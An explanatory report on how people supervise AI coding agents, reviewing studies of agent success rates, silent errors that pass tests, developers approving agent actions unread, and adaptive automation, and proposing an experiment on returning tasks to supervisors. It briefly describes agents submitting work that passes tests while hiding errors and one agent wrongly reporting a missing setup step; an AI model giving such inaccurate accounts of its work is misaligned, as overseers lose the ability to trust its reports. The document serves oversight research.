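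One person can run several agents at once. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analysed the use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. More than 10% of users ran at least three agents at the same time at some point each week.

AI agents often fail at the tasks people delegate to them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed tasks for the company's own researchers without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. It also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

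At a 46% success rate, a supervisor who hands out eight tasks can expect agents to finish three or four without help, and has to work out which ones. Checking is therefore more worthwhile than it is for a controller with a good conflict detector that rarely fails.

### Errors missed and actions approved unread

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent error, which the checks missed, in the other two. The researchers told participants in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

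Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. The share fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so 39% is not a general rate for supervisors.

Programming skill seemed to matter more than experience with agents. The six beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups were small. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than those who rarely did. If this holds up, supervisors need to maintain their programming skills, and experience with agents is no substitute.

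A visible failure may briefly make people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came in the task right after a visible failure. They fixed only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, although those 11 cases came from just six people. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had really done, and the share of silent errors they fixed rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second. Everybody got this feedback, so practice could also explain the rise.

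People can also check an agent's finished code carefully and still pay little attention to what the agent does while writing it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of action that an agent might ask to take. They found that 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. For reading passwords and other sensitive files, 21% did so, and for using the internet or outside tools, 36% did. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still approved some actions this way.

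These are self-reports, and approving a harmless command without reading it may be a sensible way to save time. But developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to approve more without review, so they weren't making up for the extra freedom with closer checks. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did.

The same survey gives little sign that supervisors are bored. Most developers (83%) said agents reduced their workload, yet 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Like the volunteers in the engine-monitoring experiments, they are busy, so underload may be a smaller problem for them than being out of the loop.

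Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents erodes the abilities that oversight requires. They recommend that employers rotate people between duties to protect their attention, and find ways to preserve their skills. Their position paper draws much of its evidence from older kinds of automation.

### Does writing the code help people check it?

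*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) compared how well people find errors in code they wrote themselves, code they produced with a chatbot, and code they had never seen. Each of the 35 participants wrote one short program by hand and another with the chatbot, and read only the description of a third task. The researchers then planted four errors in each of the participant's two programs and five in a ready-made solution to the third task.

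| Code | Average time to write it | Planted errors found | Average time spent looking for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24 min 41 s | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Produced with the chatbot | 14 min 31 s | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | – | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

Writing the code by hand took ten minutes longer than using a chatbot, but it shortened the search for errors by half a minute and raised the share of errors found by 8.5 percentage points. The difference in search time per error was barely significant (p = .043). For such small programs, writing by hand doesn't seem worth the extra time unless a missed error would be expensive.

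Memory explains part of the benefit of writing code by hand. Participants said they had found 59% of the errors in their handwritten code by remembering the original, compared with 34% for the chatbot code. Remembering one program doesn't help with checking a different one, so this experiment can't show whether a period of manual work improves later supervision.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 54 computer science students built a small web game with one of two randomly assigned tools. Some used an agent that edited the code directly, while the rest used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent users finished faster and with better results, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code.

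All the students then had to extend their game using only the chatbot, which is similar to taking over when automation stops. Those who had used the agent did slightly better because they started with better code. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version, the advantage reversed. This adjustment is risky because the tool affected that quality. It compares agent users who did unusually badly with chatbot users who did unusually well, and these two groups may differ in other ways.

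Delegation may also slow learning. Oertel and colleagues cite Shen and Tamkin's experiment with 52 developers who were new to a programming library. Those who had AI help scored lower on a later quiz, especially if they had the AI write the code.

All three experiments changed how much of the work people did, but none tested handing tasks back to them. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) models when a supervisor should take over from an agent and when the agent should get control back. In its example, an agent looked for a file in the wrong place and later wrongly reported that a setup step was missing. The supervisor in this model takes over in response to errors like these, whereas a hand-back would give the supervisor work when things were going well.

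### Supervising two uncrewed vehicles

The most similar older experiment is in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009). Sixteen young adults each ran twelve five-minute simulated reconnaissance missions with one uncrewed aircraft and one ground vehicle. They had to identify targets that the aircraft found, tell the ground vehicle whether to continue or go round an obstacle, answer radio calls and questions about the situation, and press a key whenever an icon moved on the map.

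In the static condition, software took over identifying the targets halfway through every mission. In the adaptive condition, it did so only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the icon moves up to that point. In the manual condition, people did not get this help. The table shows the results. Its first two rows cover only the second half of the missions.

| | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
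|---|---|---|---|
| Icon moves noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

People noticed significantly more moves with adaptive automation than with static automation (57.8% versus 42.9%) and reported less workload. Their awareness, as measured by the questions, did not differ significantly. The paper gives the increase in moves noticed as 54% in one place and 34% in another, but the percentages above work out to an increase of about 35%, or 15 percentage points.

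However, the two conditions were almost identical in practice. Nearly everybody fell below the threshold, so the software came on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, at the same moment as in the static ones. Even if people had noticed every move in the other four missions and none in the matching static missions, the averages would have differed by only about six points. The timing of the help can't explain a 15-point gap, which must be due to chance or some difference between the conditions that the paper doesn't describe.

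The comparison with manual work is more convincing. When automation took over one task, people had more attention for the map, just as the Descent Advisor helped controllers notice missing replies. This supports giving a busy supervisor more help, but the experiment did not test returning work to people who already had help.

A preliminary experiment with the same simulation may be more useful to supervisors of agents. People noticed only 13% of icon moves while the ground vehicle was stopped and its status bar was flashing, compared with 35% while they were working on the aircraft's targets. An approval request from one agent could similarly distract a supervisor from a problem with another.

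### A quiet hour with eight agents

Many developers already choose when to take work back from AI agents, which is a form of adaptable automation. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% said they worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. The survey didn't measure whether this made them better at checking the agent's work.

In a hypothetical case, one person supervises eight agents that maintain a ticket seller's payment software. Between 14:00 and 15:00, the agents send the supervisor almost no requests. Each finishes one change and submits it with a summary of its work and a note that the tests passed. At five minutes per summary, the supervisor could approve all eight changes in 40 minutes.

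Instead, the supervisor takes one of the eight tasks, which is to let customers get a refund for part of an order. They read the existing refund code, write the new part and try it on a test server. They discover that the bank sometimes sends the same request twice, so they add a check to prevent a double refund. The other seven agents carry on, and their finished changes wait.

At 15:00 the supervisor starts on those seven. One agent has rewritten how the system cancels orders, and all its tests pass, but a repeated cancellation would refund the customer twice. A supervisor who has just dealt with repeated requests might be more likely to try cancelling twice than one who has spent the hour approving summaries.

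Having a supervisor do a whole task is like having a controller search for conflicts instead of giving final approval, because the supervisor has to understand how the program works. If the aviation results carry over, the supervisor should catch more errors for tens of minutes and then gradually return to their usual rate. If that rate is 39%, a gain of seven or eight percentage points, in line with later research on adaptive automation, is a safer guess than the doubling in the engine-monitoring experiments.

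Researchers could test this with planted errors. They would divide supervisors at random into four groups for the quiet hour:

| Group | What its members do in the quiet hour |
|---|---|
| Summaries | Approve eight summaries |
| Same program | Do one task by hand in the program the agents are changing |
| Different program | Do one task by hand in an unrelated program |
| Close reading | Read and test one agent's change line by line |

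All participants would then spend an hour checking the same set of changes. Some of the changes would contain errors that pass the tests, but the participants wouldn't know how many. The researchers would count the errors found and the false alarms in each 20-minute period to see whether a benefit appears and how quickly it fades.

If the "same program" group were the only one to improve, the benefit would come from knowing that program. If both groups that worked by hand improved, manual work would seem to make people better at checking in general. If close reading worked as well as manual work, supervisors would not need to take a task away from an agent.

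The experiment would have to be fairly large. If individual detection rates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, each group needs about 44 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point benefit, and about 150 for the same chance of detecting an 8-point benefit. The coding experiments described above had between 35 and 54 participants in total.

### How agents differ from aircraft

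**Finished work can wait.** Unlike aircraft, which keep moving while a controller is busy, finished changes can sit in a queue. A supervisor can therefore schedule a hand-back without waiting for a lull, then check the waiting changes straight afterwards, when any benefit should be greatest. In the example, seven changes are waiting at 15:00, which will take 35 minutes to check. If the agents keep producing eight changes an hour, the supervisor has 20 spare minutes an hour and clears the backlog in an hour and three quarters. A supervisor who feels pressed to clear it faster may check less carefully and lose the benefit of the hand-back.

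Some of the agents' work can't wait until a supervisor finishes a task by hand. An agent about to delete data or change a live system needs an answer before it goes ahead, and one allowed to act without asking won't stop until the supervisor is free. Before starting a task by hand, a supervisor should make sure the agents can't do anything irreversible in the meantime.

**The agent may do the job better.** A controller who checks five aircraft for conflicts delays nobody, but in Oertel and colleagues' experiment, programming by hand took 70% longer than programming with a chatbot. The chatbot ran on a fairly small model that the researchers hosted themselves, so the gap is probably wider with the best agents of late 2026. Quality can suffer too, as it did for the students who built their game without an agent.

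One solution is for the agent to do the same task separately, so that the supervisor can compare the two versions and use the better one. This uses computing time but protects quality, and the supervisor would see what they and the agent had each missed. Another solution is for the supervisor to take back the kinds of work that agents do badly. By OpenAI's estimates, little would be lost if a person wrote code for running models, where agents usually fail. More would be lost if a person took over monitoring training runs.

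Supervisors also get some work back whether they want it or not. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI needed at least one human intervention. These interventions may keep people involved, but they come when something has gone wrong, and the supervisor has to start in the middle of unfamiliar work. The Swedish controllers had a similar worry, that they would be left with only the difficult cases.

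**Agent tasks vary.** A controller searches for the same kind of conflict all day, so practice in one hour should be useful in the next. A supervisor's eight agents might be working on payments, a database, a website and user instructions. Writing a refund function by hand probably won't help the supervisor check the instructions. Handing tasks back should therefore work best when all the agents work on one program. For other supervisors, manual work may mainly help maintain general skills over months, which an experiment of an hour or two can't measure.

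**Agents that make few requests may still produce a lot to check.** A controller with only five aircraft in a sector has less to watch, but agents that stop asking for approval may just have permission to carry on, and could be producing more than ever. *ParallelPilot* (2026) cites estimates that an agent writes 140 to 200 lines of code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. Even at 140 lines a minute, an agent that works undisturbed for ten minutes writes 1,400 lines, which would take a person 35 to 70 minutes to read. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up.

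The most serious problems may also be where nobody asks the supervisor to look. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes one operator whose agents built and maintained a platform. Trying changes in a test environment worked well for anything the operator could see. The clearest failures were in backups, audits, monitoring and automatic recovery, where the operator could rely only on the software's own reports.

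The number of approval requests would be a bad trigger for returning tasks to the supervisor. Requests can be rare while thousands of lines are still unread, and a returned task could take the supervisor away from reading them. It would be safer to count the unchecked changes, giving more weight to those that could do serious harm, and to offer the supervisor a task only when that total is low.
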